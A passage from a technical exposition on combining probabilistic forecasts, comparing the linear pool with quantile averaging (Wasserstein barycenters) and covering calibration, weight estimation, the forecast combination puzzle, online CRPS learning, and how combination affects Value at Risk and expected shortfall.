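Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, finds that how underconfident the linear pool is depends on how much the candidates disagree. Krüger also shows that quantile averaging can be better calibrated than the linear pool but has a similar failing, because averaging the quantiles of auto-calibrated forecasts doesn't give an auto-calibrated forecast. Forecasts are auto-calibrated if, whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow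 that distribution.

In the example of two forecasters who each see half of the information, the outcome is A + B plus noise, where all three terms are independent with variance 1, and the forecasters issue N(A, 2) and N(B, 2). Their barycenter is N((A + B)/2, 2). The difference between the outcome and the barycenter's mean is (A + B)/2 plus the noise. This difference has variance 1.5, so the barycenter is too wide. Averaging the two means cancels some of the forecasters' error, but averaging the quantiles leaves the stated spread unchanged. The linear pool is even wider because it adds the disagreement between A and B to that spread.

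| Forecast | Stated variance | Variance of the PIT | Outcomes inside the 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.5 on average | 0.062 | 96% |
| Barycenter | 2 | 0.070 | 94% |
| Normal with the same mean and the right variance | 1.5 | 0.083 | 90% |

### What if the candidates are overconfident?

The theorem about underconfidence assumes calibrated candidates. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that in applications the candidates are often too narrow, and that the linear pool's tendency to add spread helps explain its success. If the added spread roughly offsets the candidates' narrowness, removing it makes the forecast worse.

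Cooke objects that quantile averaging leads to overconfidence, because the barycenter reduces the variance regardless of how good the candidate forecasts are. Cooke finds this overconfidence in a collection of 49 expert-judgement studies, while Lichtendahl and colleagues report better results for quantile averaging on surveys of economic forecasters.

The theoretical objection is strongest when the forecasts are far apart. If the forecasters who issued N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) were both calibrated, with independent errors, the gap between their means would have a standard deviation of 1.41, and a gap of 4 or more would occur only about once in 200 forecasts. A gap that size therefore suggests that at least one of them has understated the uncertainty. The linear pool's variance increases with the gap, although only by a mechanical rule, whereas the barycenter's variance stays at the stated value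 of 1.

Cooke also describes quantile averaging through densities. The slope of a quantile function at level u is one divided by the density at that quantile. Differentiating Q_B(u) = Σ w_j Q_j(u) therefore gives

1 / f_B(Q_B(u)) = Σ w_j / f_j(Q_j(u)),

where f_B is the barycenter's density and f_j is candidate j's. In other words, the barycenter's density at its own quantile is the weighted harmonic mean of the candidates' densities at theirs. Harmonic means stay close to the smallest number in the set. For 0.01 and 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.5, the geometric mean is about 0.1 and the harmonic mean is 0.0198. Cooke argues that this keeps the density low in the tails and so concentrates the forecast in the middle.

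The barycenter is narrower than the linear pool because it matches the candidates by probability level. At the median, the barycenter of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) combines the candidates' densities at 0 and at 4, which are both 0.40. The linear pool combines their densities at the same point, 2, where both are only 0.05. The barycenter's density at each level is the harmonic mean of the candidates' densities at that level, but this isn't the main reason it is narrow. Where those densities differ, an ordinary average would be higher than the harmonic mean, which would put neighbouring quantiles closer together and make the forecast even narrower.

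The linear pool's extra width does not always help either. Gneiting and Ranjan show that the pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed candidate, as measured by the variance of its PIT. If outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the candidates are N(0, 2) and N(0, 3), every choice of weights gives a forecast that is too wide. The barycenter is too wide as well, because its standard deviation also lies between those of the two candidates. In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) treat the choice between the methods as an empirical question and propose a family of combinations that lie between them.

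### Is the disagreement noise or real uncertainty?

Howerton and colleagues argue that each method rests on an assumption about why the candidates differ. Quantile averaging suits candidates that are noisy versions of one underlying forecast, because their differences are then like sampling error and should be averaged away. The linear pool suits candidates that describe alternative possible futures, only one of which will happen. Their disagreement is then part of the uncertainty about the future, and the combined forecast should keep it.

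The CRPS shows what is at stake for N(0, 1) and N(4, 1). Lower scores are better:

| Outcome | Average of the candidates' scores | Linear pool | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 or 4 | 1.83 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 7.44 | 6.72 | 7.44 |

The linear pool beats the average of its candidates by 0.72 in every row. Krüger proves that the linear pool's advantage over the weighted average score equals a measure of the candidates' disagreement, so it doesn't depend on the outcome. The result holds for the CRPS and for a wider family of scoring rules called kernel scores. The barycenter also never scores worse than the average of its candidates on the CRPS, but its advantage does depend on the outcome. The advantage is large when the outcome falls between the candidates' centres and almost zero when the outcome lies far beyond both.

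If the disagreement is noise and outcomes follow N(2, 1), the barycenter is exactly right, and using the linear pool instead raises the expected CRPS by 0.25. If one of the two forecasters is right and nobody can tell which, the linear pool is exactly right, and using the barycenter instead also raises the expected CRPS by 0.25. The two increases are equal because the CRPS measures the gap between two distributions symmetrically, a property that Krüger emphasises. Someone who cares only about the CRPS should therefore choose between these two forecasts according to which case is more likely.

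The log score penalty for using the barycenter when one forecaster is right is about 1.4, compared with about 0.9 for using the linear pool when the barycenter is right. The first penalty is larger because N(2, 1) gives a low density to outcomes near 0 and 4.

Howerton and colleagues tested the distinction by simulating an outbreak in a population of 1,000. Four models forecast the total number of cases over a year. Their transmission rates differed, and in one version of the experiment, immunity lasted in two of the models and faded in the other two. If immunity lasts, the total can't exceed 1,000. If it fades, the disease either dies out after the first wave, with a total of 500 to 1,000 cases, or keeps circulating and produces 1,500 to 2,000.

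The linear pool had peaks in both of these ranges. The barycenter's upper peak was between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between the two real possibilities. Howerton and colleagues drew outcomes from ten versions of the truth, half with lasting immunity and half with fading immunity. The linear pool had the better CRPS for 84 percent of the outcomes.

The same models also forecast the number of new cases in the worst week. Immunity hardly affects this number because later waves are smaller than the first, so the models disagreed mostly because of their transmission rates. The barycenter had the better CRPS for 54 percent of outcomes. This rose to 71 percent when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates, which is close to the case of pure noise. Neither method was always better, even with the same four models and outbreak.

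The simulation's designers knew which kind of disagreement they had because they chose the truth. A forecaster may not know this, and one set of candidates can contain both kinds. For example, two groups of models might disagree about immunity, while the models within each group differ only because they estimated transmission from noisy data. Howerton and colleagues suggest that such cases may need different methods within and between groups. In this example, that would mean averaging quantiles within each group and then averaging the two groups' probabilities.

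Outside epidemiology, *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends averaging probabilities when models make mutually exclusive assumptions. For experts who have already weighed everything they know, it recommends a third rule, the geometric mean of the odds.

Even Cooke recommends averaging quantiles in one situation, which he calls interpolating as opposed to combining. Suppose experts have described their uncertainty about how far a plume of pollution spreads sideways at 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and a model needs a distribution for 15. If the two answers are N(10, 1) and N(18, 4), the barycenter is N(14, 2.25), a sensible intermediate distribution. The linear pool has a variance of 18.5, far more than the variance at either distance. The two distributions answer different questions, so the difference between their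 means is not a sign of uncertainty at 15 kilometres.

### Outcomes that cannot happen

Suppose one forecaster is certain that a quantity will be 0 and another is certain that it will be 10. With equal weights, the linear pool gives probability one half each to 0 and 10. The barycenter averages the forecasts' quantiles, which are all 0 for the first and all 10 for the second, so it puts all its probability on 5, a value both forecasters ruled out.

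If the forecasts were readings from two imperfect thermometers, 5 would be a reasonable best guess, and the linear pool's two spikes would make little sense. But certainty about 5 would still be unjustified, because at least one of the thermometers must be off by 5 degrees or more. The barycenter averages out the disagreement as if it were noise, but does not widen the result to allow for the noise that remains.

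Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and suppose two forecasters put the chance of yes at 20 and 60 percent. The first forecaster's quantile function is 0 up to level 0.8 and 1 above it. The second's is 0 up to level 0.4 and 1 above it. Averaging them with equal weights gives:

| Probability levels | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
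| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So the barycenter gives a 40 percent chance to no, 20 percent to yes, and 40 percent to an outcome of one half, which can't happen. The linear pool gives yes a 40 percent chance. In general, the barycenter gives the impossible outcome a probability equal to the difference between the two forecasters' probabilities.

Restricting the barycenter to the outcomes 0 and 1 doesn't help much. Changing a 20 percent forecast to 60 percent moves 0.4 of the probability a distance of 1, so the squared distance between two yes-or-no forecasts is the difference between their probabilities. Minimizing a weighted sum of these differences gives a median. If two equally weighted forecasters say 20 and 60 percent, every answer from 20 to 60 percent minimizes the sum. The linear pool is the better tool for yes-or-no questions.

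Taylor and Meng exclude forecasts of this kind from quantile averaging because a flat stretch in a distribution function makes the quantile at that height ambiguous. The usual convention for Q(u) removes the ambiguity, which affects only isolated levels, but the barycenter can still give probability to one half, which is not a possible outcome. The problem is milder for large counts, where a barycenter that gives some probability to 312.5 hospital admissions needs only rounding.

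### Changing the scale

The barycenter depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose two equally weighted forecasts of a loss have medians of 10 and 1,000. Their barycenter has a median of 505. If the forecasters work with the base-10 logarithm of the loss instead, the medians are 1 and 3, their average is 2, and converting back gives a loss of 100, about a fifth of the first answer.

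The linear pool doesn't have this problem. A loss below 100 is the same event as a base-10 logarithm below 2, so each forecaster's probability for it, and therefore the average, is the same on both scales. A single quantile also converts correctly between scales, but an average of quantiles generally does not, because the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms. Changes of unit, such as dollars to euros or Celsius to Fahrenheit, don't cause the problem because they only shift or stretch the scale.

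Whether the two methods give the same mean also depends on the scale. If both loss forecasts are lognormal and their logarithms have the same standard deviation, a barycenter computed on the original scale has the same mean as the linear pool, while one computed on the log scale has a mean about a fifth as large. For an insurer setting a premium, the choice of scale could matter more than the choice of weights.

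The distance used to define the barycenter is therefore a substantive assumption. On the original scale, moving from 10 to 20 is the same distance as moving from 1,000 to 1,010, while on the log scale it is the same distance as moving from 1,000 to 2,000. The log scale is often more natural for quantities that grow by percentages, but it cannot be used if the loss can be zero.

Taking the weighted median of the quantiles avoids the issue whenever that median is unique, because an increasing change of scale keeps the quantiles in the same order. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) finds that this method is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But with only two equally weighted forecasts, as here, the median is not unique, so someone still has to choose one.

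## How are the weights chosen?

Equal weights are the usual starting point, and they are hard to beat. Someone with past data can instead look for the weights that would have worked best. If the data include a whole sample from the distribution that the candidates describe, such as a year of insurance claims, one can choose the weights that bring the barycenter closest to the sample in Wasserstein distance. Most forecasts, however, can be checked against only one outcome each. The Wasserstein distance then favours overconfident candidates, so a proper score such as the CRPS is a better criterion.

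### Why equal weights do so well

In the studies that Wang and colleagues review, the simple average often outperforms more complicated weighting. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that the best of the weighting schemes Stock and Watson compared were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. Most of this evidence is about point forecasts, but the puzzle also arises for combined distributions.

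The main explanation is the error in estimating the weights. Suppose two forecasts of inflation are both right on average, and their errors are independent with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so the better forecast gets 0.545. The mean of the barycenter is the weighted average of the forecasts' means, and its error variance is 0.5455 with these weights and 0.55 with equal weights. So knowing the best weights exactly would reduce the error variance by less than one percent.

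In practice, forecasters have to estimate the best weights. Doing so by regression from n past forecasts adds about 0.5455/n to the error variance, so the estimated weights do worse than equal weights until n reaches about 120, which is 30 years of quarterly forecasts. If the variances were 1 and 4 instead, equal weights would give an error variance of 1.25 and the best weights would give 0.8, so a few past forecasts would be enough to justify unequal weights.

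Smith and Wallis gave this explanation in 2009 and showed that the simple average can perform best when the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that Huang and Lee suggested the best weights may often be close to equal because the candidates are all rather weak.

Differences between weighting schemes are also hard to detect. When two combinations use the same models with different weights, random variation in the models can hide even large differences due to the weights, according to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023). A test that finds no significant difference between equal and fitted weights is therefore weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

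### Fitting the barycenter to a sample

Suppose an insurer has several candidate distributions for the size of a claim and a sample of actual claims. One way to weight the candidates is to minimize the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between their barycenter and the sample. *Model averaging in the space of probability distributions* (Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos, 2025) applies this method to Norwegian fire claims, building on a 2018 paper by Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos.

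Let Q₀ be the quantile function of the sample, a step function that runs through the observations in order. The weights minimize

½ ∫₀¹ (Σ w_j Q_j(u) − Q₀(u))² du,

where the factor of ½ is only for convenience. Expanding the square gives

½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j G_ij − Σ_j w_j g_j + constant,

with G_ij = ∫ Q_i(u) Q_j(u) du and g_j = ∫ Q_j(u) Q₀(u) du. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one. This is a quadratic program, meaning a quadratic function to minimize under linear constraints. The function is convex, because its double sum is the integral of a square, so every local minimum is also a global one. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

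Take the candidates N(−1, 1) and N(3, 4), and suppose the sample is so large that it is practically identical to its source, N(0, 4). With weight w on the first candidate, the barycenter has mean 3 − 4w and standard deviation 2 − w. The target has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so the squared distance is

(3 − 4w)² + w² = 9 − 24w + 17w².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 34w = 24, so w = 24/34, or about 0.706. The fitted barycenter has mean 0.18 and standard deviation 1.29, and its squared distance from the target is 0.53, compared with 1.25 for equal weights.

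The fitted barycenter is still much too narrow. Its standard deviation lies between those of the candidates, so it could reach 2 only if all the weight were on the second candidate, whose mean is 3. A linear pool with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.18, although its shape is not normal.

The fit would be perfect if the weights did not have to sum to one. Weights of 1.2 and 0.4 give a mean of −1.2 + 1.2 = 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. But if both forecasters later issued N(10, 1), the combined forecast would have mean 16. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, find that most combination methods require weights that are non-negative and sum to one. They add that weights summing to one keep a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased. For barycenters, non-negative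 weights also guarantee a valid quantile function.

### What more data can and cannot fix

With a small sample, the fitted weights partly reflect chance. Androulakis and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, the fitted barycenter converges, with probability one, to the barycenter closest to the true target. This also holds when the candidates are themselves estimated from samples, provided those samples grow too.

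In the proof, the sample quantile functions converge to the true ones, so the numbers G_ij and g_j converge too. Because the permitted weights are bounded, the function to minimize then converges uniformly over them, and its minimizers can only approach minimizers of the limiting function. Androulakis and colleagues phrase this in terms of Γ-convergence, a type of convergence designed for studying the minimizers of functions.

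The 2025 version of the theorem assumed that every distribution has bounded support, meaning that outcomes can't exceed some fixed limit. This excluded the normal and Weibull distributions used in the paper's own simulations. In a 2026 revision with a new title, Androulakis and colleagues require only finite variance, which both have. The theorem still excludes losses with infinite variance, but the 2-Wasserstein distance doesn't work for those.

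The theorem guarantees convergence to the best barycenter, which may not be the target. In the example above, the fit would stay at a distance of 0.73 from N(0, 4) however large the sample. The theorem also requires independent observations from one unchanging target, which is a strong assumption for claims that change from year to year.

The optimal weights need not be unique. For the candidates N(0, 1), N(2, 1) and N(4, 1), putting all the weight on the middle candidate gives N(2, 1), and so does splitting it equally between the other two. The 2026 revision proves that all optimal weights give the same barycenter. If two sets of optimal weights differ by h_j, the squared distance between their barycenters is the integral of (Σ h_j Q_j(u))², which must be zero.

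As a result, a candidate's weight is a poor measure of its quality. In the last example, the middle candidate could be exactly right and still get a weight of zero.

The 2026 simulations show the same thing with distributions that are merely similar. Androulakis and colleagues generated 5, 10 or 20 candidates, chose true weights, and drew samples from the resulting barycenter. Each setting had 1,000 repetitions. These are the averages for gamma distributions with a baseline shape of 1:

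| Candidates | Sample size | Distance from the true barycenter | Total absolute error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.106 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.120 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.50 |

With 10,000 observations, using 20 candidates instead of 5 hardly affects the distance but makes the weights much less accurate. A total error of 0.50 means that a quarter of the weight is on the wrong candidates.

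The method performed worst on Weibull distributions with a baseline shape of 0.7, where some candidates had shapes as low as 0.28 and therefore very long upper tails. With five candidates, the average distance fell only from 1.69 at 100 observations to 0.62 at 10,000, probably because squared distances give a few very large observations a lot of influence. All of these simulations used a barycenter of the candidates as the target, so they don't test what happens when no barycenter fits well.

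The 2026 revision also compares fitted and equal weights on real data. The aim was to reproduce the distribution of daily maximum temperatures at ten sites in Thessaly, in central Greece, from the distributions at 35 other sites. Androulakis and colleagues fitted the weights over rolling three-year windows and tested them on each year from 1984 to 2019. Fitted weights reduced the Wasserstein distance by about 70 to 75 percent on average at nine of the ten sites, and by 20 to 25 percent at the tenth.

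This is far better than the combination puzzle would suggest, but the task suits fitted weights unusually well. Climate differences between a coastal site and an inland plain are large and persist from year to year, so the best weights are probably far from equal. Three years of daily data also provide more than a thousand observations for fitting them. Few forecasters of inflation or portfolio losses have either advantage.

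### Do penalties help?

Statisticians often guard against overfitting by adding a penalty on the weights. The 2025 version used two standard penalties, LASSO and ridge, and a mixture of them called the elastic net. The LASSO penalty is a multiple λ of the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the ridge penalty is a multiple of the sum of their squares. In ordinary regression, where the coefficients can take any value, LASSO sets some of them to exactly zero and ridge shrinks them all towards zero.

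When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the sum of their absolute values is always one, so the LASSO penalty is constant and can't change which weights are best. Taylor and Wang (2025) point this out in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*. They add that the ridge penalty is smallest when all the weights are equal, so it pulls them towards equality. They credit this observation to a 2023 paper by Diebold and colleagues.

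In the example with N(−1, 1) and N(3, 4), adding a ridge penalty of ½λ(w² + (1 − w)²) to half the squared distance moves the best weight to

w = (12 + λ) / (17 + 2λ).

This weight is 0.706 without a penalty, 0.59 at λ = 10, and close to 0.5 when λ is very large. Since equal weights usually do well, a ridge penalty is a sensible compromise between fitted and equal weights.

Yet the 2025 version reports that LASSO and the elastic net removed candidates. This effect must come from the algorithm, which sets negative weights to zero after each step and divides the rest by their sum. Suppose the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without a penalty, and the LASSO part of the step subtracts 0.15 from each. That leaves 0.45, 0.15 and −0.05, which the algorithm turns into 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If it instead moved to the nearest permitted weights, it would add 0.15 back to each and restore the original weights.

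Rescaling distorts the ridge fit as well. The 2025 formula for ridge first solves the problem without requiring the weights to sum to one, and then truncates and rescales. In the example this gives

w = (30 + 2λ) / (40 + 6λ),

which starts at 0.75 instead of 0.706, passes through equal weights at λ = 10 and heads towards one third. So a strong penalty pulls the weights past equality.

The simulations in the 2025 version therefore need careful reading. In the first experiment, the target was N(0, 1) and the candidates were normal distributions with randomly altered means and standard deviations. Ridge came closest to the target in seven of nine settings, but often by a small margin. With five candidates and 500 observations, for example, the average distance was 0.0472 with ridge and 0.0483 without a penalty. LASSO was worse than no penalty in all nine settings, although an exact LASSO fit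 would have matched the unpenalized one.

The second experiment used Weibull distributions, and the gains were much larger. With ten candidates, 500 observations and a target with shape parameter 0.7, the elastic net reduced the average distance to the target from 0.387 to 0.235.

In this same setting, however, the unpenalized fits were farther from the sample than the elastic net fits, with an average distance of 0.407 compared with 0.240. That can't happen if the weights are computed exactly, because the unpenalized weights are by definition the ones that bring the barycenter closest to the sample. The paper's formula finds the best weights that sum to one, allowing negative ones, and then projects them onto the permitted set. This is exact if no weight is negative. Otherwise, setting one candidate's weight to zero changes the best weights for the others, and the projection generally does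 not find them. The improvement credited to penalties may therefore come partly from correcting a poor solution.

The 2025 version also chose λ by minimizing the distance to the same sample it used to fit the weights. If the weights are solved for exactly, no penalty could do better than λ = 0 on that criterion. Taylor and Wang instead choose the strength of their ridge penalties using the last quarter of their estimation sample, because held-back data can reveal overfitting.

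The 2026 revision drops the penalties. LASSO isn't needed to remove candidates, because the constraints can already do so. If the target in the example were N(−2, 1), the best permitted weights would be 1 and 0.

### When each forecast has only one outcome

Fitting to a sample works when many observations share one target distribution, but an inflation forecaster issues a new distribution every quarter and then sees only one number. Treating each number as a sample of size one and averaging the squared Wasserstein distances over many quarters can give misleading weights.

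The quantile function of a single outcome y is flat, with the value y at every level. The squared distance from a forecast with quantile function Q is therefore

∫₀¹ (Q(u) − y)² du = variance + (mean − y)²,

where the mean and variance are those of the forecast. For any given mean, the penalty is lowest when the variance is zero. Averaging over more outcomes doesn't help, since the variance is added to the penalty every time.

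Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 9), one candidate always issues N(0, 9) and another always issues N(0, 1). The correct candidate has an expected penalty of 9 + 9 = 18 and the overconfident one has 1 + 9 = 10, so a barycenter fitted this way would give the overconfident candidate all the weight. Fitting to the pooled sample of outcomes would avoid the mistake here, because each candidate's forecast is always the same, but it doesn't work when candidates issue a different distribution each time.

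The CRPS avoids the mistake in both cases. In this example, its expected value is 1.69 for the correct candidate and 1.96 for the overconfident one. Another way to write the score shows why:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F. The first term is the 1-Wasserstein distance from the forecast to the outcome, and on its own it would also favour forecasts that are too narrow. The second term gives credit for spread, by exactly enough to make the score proper. The same correction doesn't rescue the squared distance. Half the expected squared difference between two draws is the variance, so subtracting it leaves (mean − y)², which ignores the spread completely.

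The CRPS is also easy to minimize over the barycenter's weights. In terms of the quantile loss, the barycenter's score is

CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ L_u(y, Σ w_j Q_j(u)) du.

At each level u, the quantile loss is the larger of u(y − q) and (1 − u)(q − y). Both are linear in q, so their maximum is convex in q. The quantile q = Σ w_j Q_j(u) is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in the weights too. Integrating the loss over levels and summing it over past outcomes preserves convexity. Any local minimum a solver finds is therefore a global minimum. Replacing the integral with a sum over a grid of levels turns the problem into a linear program.

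The log score of a barycenter is not always convex in the weights. For example, if the candidates are N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) and the outcome is 0, the penalty is log(3 − 2w) plus a constant, where w is the weight on the first candidate. This is concave in w. For the linear pool, both scores are convex in the weights.

Each method needs its own weights. In the earlier example with these two candidates and outcomes from N(0, 6), equal weights gave an expected CRPS of 1.395 for the barycenter and 1.406 for the linear pool. The best weight on N(0, 1) is 0.28 for the barycenter and 0.22 for the linear pool. These weights improve the scores to 1.382 and 1.385 and remove about three-quarters of the difference between the methods.

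The CRPS can replace the Wasserstein distance even when there is a full sample. With fixed candidates, minimizing the average CRPS is the same as minimizing the integrated squared gap between the barycenter's distribution function and the sample's. In the example with candidates N(−1, 1) and N(3, 4) and target N(0, 4), the CRPS gives the first candidate a weight of 0.725, compared with 0.706 under the Wasserstein distance.

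Users may care about something other than a low CRPS. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, point out that the forecast with the lowest CRPS may not lead to the lowest inventory costs. Taylor and Wang want to forecast VaR and ES, so they fit their weights to a score for those two measures instead.

### Updating the weights after each outcome

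Refitting the weights on all past data after every outcome can be slow, so online methods update the existing weights using only the latest outcome. A simple rule multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to sum to one. The learning rate η controls how quickly the weights change. If η is 1 and two equally weighted candidates have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, their weights become 0.57 and 0.43.

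*CRPS Learning* (Berrisch and Ziel, 2021) relates this rule to Bayesian model averaging. An approximate version of Bayesian averaging uses the same exponential formula but replaces past forecasting losses with a measure of each model's fit to its data, adjusted for the number of parameters.

The simple rule tends to put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest total loss. This works poorly when, for example, one candidate is always 1 too high and another always 1.1 too low, because a nearly equal weighting would be almost perfect. The usual remedy is to judge each candidate by how much moving the combined forecast towards it would have helped. To do this, the algorithm replaces each candidate's loss with its quantile multiplied by the slope of the loss at the combined forecast.

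Suppose two candidates put the 95 percent quantile of a loss at 2 and 4, so equal weights give a combined quantile of 3. If the loss is above 3, the slope is −0.95, and the update raises the logarithm of the ratio between the second and first weights by 0.95 × 2 × η. If the loss is below 3, the slope is 0.05, and the logarithm falls by 0.05 × 2 × η. One outcome above the combined quantile therefore offsets nineteen below it. The updates cancel on average when 5 percent of outcomes exceed the combined quantile, which is the correct rate for a 95 percent quantile.

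Berrisch and Ziel use a refinement called Bernstein online aggregation, which gives each candidate its own learning rate and adjusts it according to how variable the candidate's results have been. They show that the method's average loss approaches that of the fixed weights that turn out best in hindsight. Apart from a very slowly growing factor, the gap shrinks at least as fast as √(log J / t), where J is the number of candidates and t is the number of past forecasts. Quadrupling the number of forecasts therefore roughly halves this bound. The bound grows only slowly with the number of candidates, so large pools are less of a problem than they are for many fitting methods.

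The guarantee requires the variability of the candidates' relative performance to stabilize over time. It also doesn't ensure that the best fixed weights are much better than equal ones. If they aren't, the algorithm can perform worse than equal weights for a long time.

Online learning works for the linear pool too. *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score* (2019) proves that the CRPS is mixable, a property that lets Vovk's aggregating algorithm combine distribution functions with a strong bound on excess loss. The bound for a plain weighted average is four times as large, but the two methods had similar total losses in the paper's experiments. A 2024 method by Van der Meer, Pinson, Camal and Kariniotakis also learns online from the CRPS. Wang, Kang and colleagues class it as nonlinear pooling, which aims to recalibrate the combined distribution as well as weight the candidates.

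### Different weights at different levels

One candidate may be good at the centre of the distribution and another in the tails. Berrisch and Ziel therefore let the weights depend on the probability level:

Q(u) = Σ w_j(u) Q_j(u).

The CRPS is an integral of quantile losses, so one can minimize the loss at each level separately. The best level-specific weights can't do worse than the best constant weights, since constant weights are one of the options. Berrisch and Ziel prove that level-specific weights do strictly better unless the best weights are the same at every level. They expect a gain, for example, when one candidate allows only positive values and another allows negative ones, because the two must then differ in accuracy at the low levels.

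This result concerns the best possible weights, but in practice the weights must be estimated. With five candidates and a forecast at each percentile from 1 to 99, constant weights have four free parameters and level-specific weights have 396. The extra parameters make the estimation error behind the combination puzzle much more serious, especially in the tails, where few outcomes carry information about the right weights. Berrisch and Ziel reduce this error by smoothing the weights across levels, so that neighbouring levels share information. Very strong smoothing can make the weights constant again.

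*Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (2023) uses this approach with online updates and chooses the amount of smoothing based on past performance. *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) also lets the weights differ between quantities that are forecast together.

With level-specific weights, the result is generally no longer the Wasserstein barycenter of the candidates, because no single set of weights applies to the distances. The combined quantiles may not even form a valid quantile function. For example, if N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) get weights of 0.2 and 0.8 at the median and equal weights at the 60 percent level, the combined median is 3.2 but the combined 60 percent quantile is 2.25. When a lower quantile exceeds a higher one like this, it is called quantile crossing, and it can't happen with constant non-negative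 weights.

The simplest remedy is to sort the combined quantiles, which here makes the median 2.25 and the 60 percent quantile 3.2. Berrisch and Ziel recommend always doing this because it never increases the total quantile loss. The reason is that the loss can be written as

L_u(y, q) = max(q − y, 0) + u(y − q).

Swapping two quantiles between levels leaves the sum of the first terms unchanged. The sum of the second terms falls by the difference between the levels times the difference between the quantiles. In the example, the decrease is 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.095, whatever the outcome.

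## What does it do to Value at Risk and expected shortfall?

The barycenter's VaR and ES are exactly the weighted averages of the candidates' VaR and ES, whatever the shapes of the forecasts. The linear pool's ES is never lower than the barycenter's, but its VaR can be higher or lower. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) with equal weights, the figures at the 99 percent level are:

| Forecast | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
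| N(0, 1) | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| N(4, 1) | 6.33 | 6.67 |
| Barycenter | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Linear pool | 6.05 | 6.42 |

### Averaging the risk figures is exact

VaR at level α is the quantile at that level, so the formula for the barycenter's quantiles gives its VaR directly:

VaR_α(barycenter) = Q_B(α) = Σ w_j Q_j(α) = Σ w_j VaR_α(F_j).

ES is the average of the quantiles from α up to 1. Because the weights are the same at every level, they can come outside the integral:

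ES_α(barycenter) = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ Σ w_j Q_j(u) du = Σ w_j ES_α(F_j), with u running from α to 1.

The proof works for discrete losses too, and it needs only that each candidate's ES is finite.

A risk manager who averages several models' VaR and ES with one set of weights is therefore already using the barycenter. This calculation doesn't require full distributions, but the linear pool does. When Taylor and Wang wanted to average the probabilities from 90 methods of forecasting stock-market losses, only 23 came with a full distribution. For the other 67, they had to search for a skewed Student t distribution that roughly reproduced each method's VaR and ES.

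VaR and ES must have the same weights. Suppose one model has a VaR of 2 and an ES of 3, and another has a VaR of 6 and an ES of 8. Taking VaR from the second model and ES from the first gives a VaR of 6 and an ES of 3, which no distribution can have. Taylor and Wang test one method that avoids this by using one set of weights for VaR and another for the gap between VaR and ES. The gap then can't be negative, but the result is generally not a barycenter of the candidates.

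The VaR of the median forecast equals the median of the models' VaRs, but its ES can differ from the median of their ES figures. Suppose the worst 1 percent of cases is divided into a milder half and a worse half, and three models forecast losses of 10 and 60, 20 and 30, and 30 and 40 in the two halves. Averaging each model's two losses gives ES figures of 35, 25 and 35, whose median is 35. The median forecast instead takes the median loss in each half, which gives 20 and 40, so its ES is 30.

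For candidates from one location-scale family, the barycenter's VaR is the average location plus the average scale times the VaR of the family's standard distribution, and the same holds for ES. *Risk Measures Estimation Under Wasserstein Barycenter* (Arias-Serna, Loubes and Caro-Lopera, 2020) gives formulas for both. It states its ES formula for every location-scale family, but the formula is correct for normal distributions and wrong for some others. For a standard Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it gives an ES of 1.8 at the 99 percent level, which is impossible because ES cannot be less than VaR, and the VaR is 4.5. The correct ES is 7.0.

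Other risk measures also average exactly if they scale with the size of the loss and add up across comonotone losses, which are losses that all reach their level-u quantiles together. This is because the barycenter is the distribution of the weighted sum Σ w_j X_j when the losses X_j follow the candidates and are comonotone. *Characterization, Robustness and Aggregation of Signed Choquet Integrals* (Wang, Wei and Willmot, 2019) shows that additivity across comonotone losses characterises the signed Choquet integrals, a class that includes VaR, ES and the width of a prediction interval but not the variance.

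### Why the linear pool's ES is never lower

The proof uses another formula for ES:

ES_α(F) = min over c of { c + E(X − c)₊ / (1 − α) },

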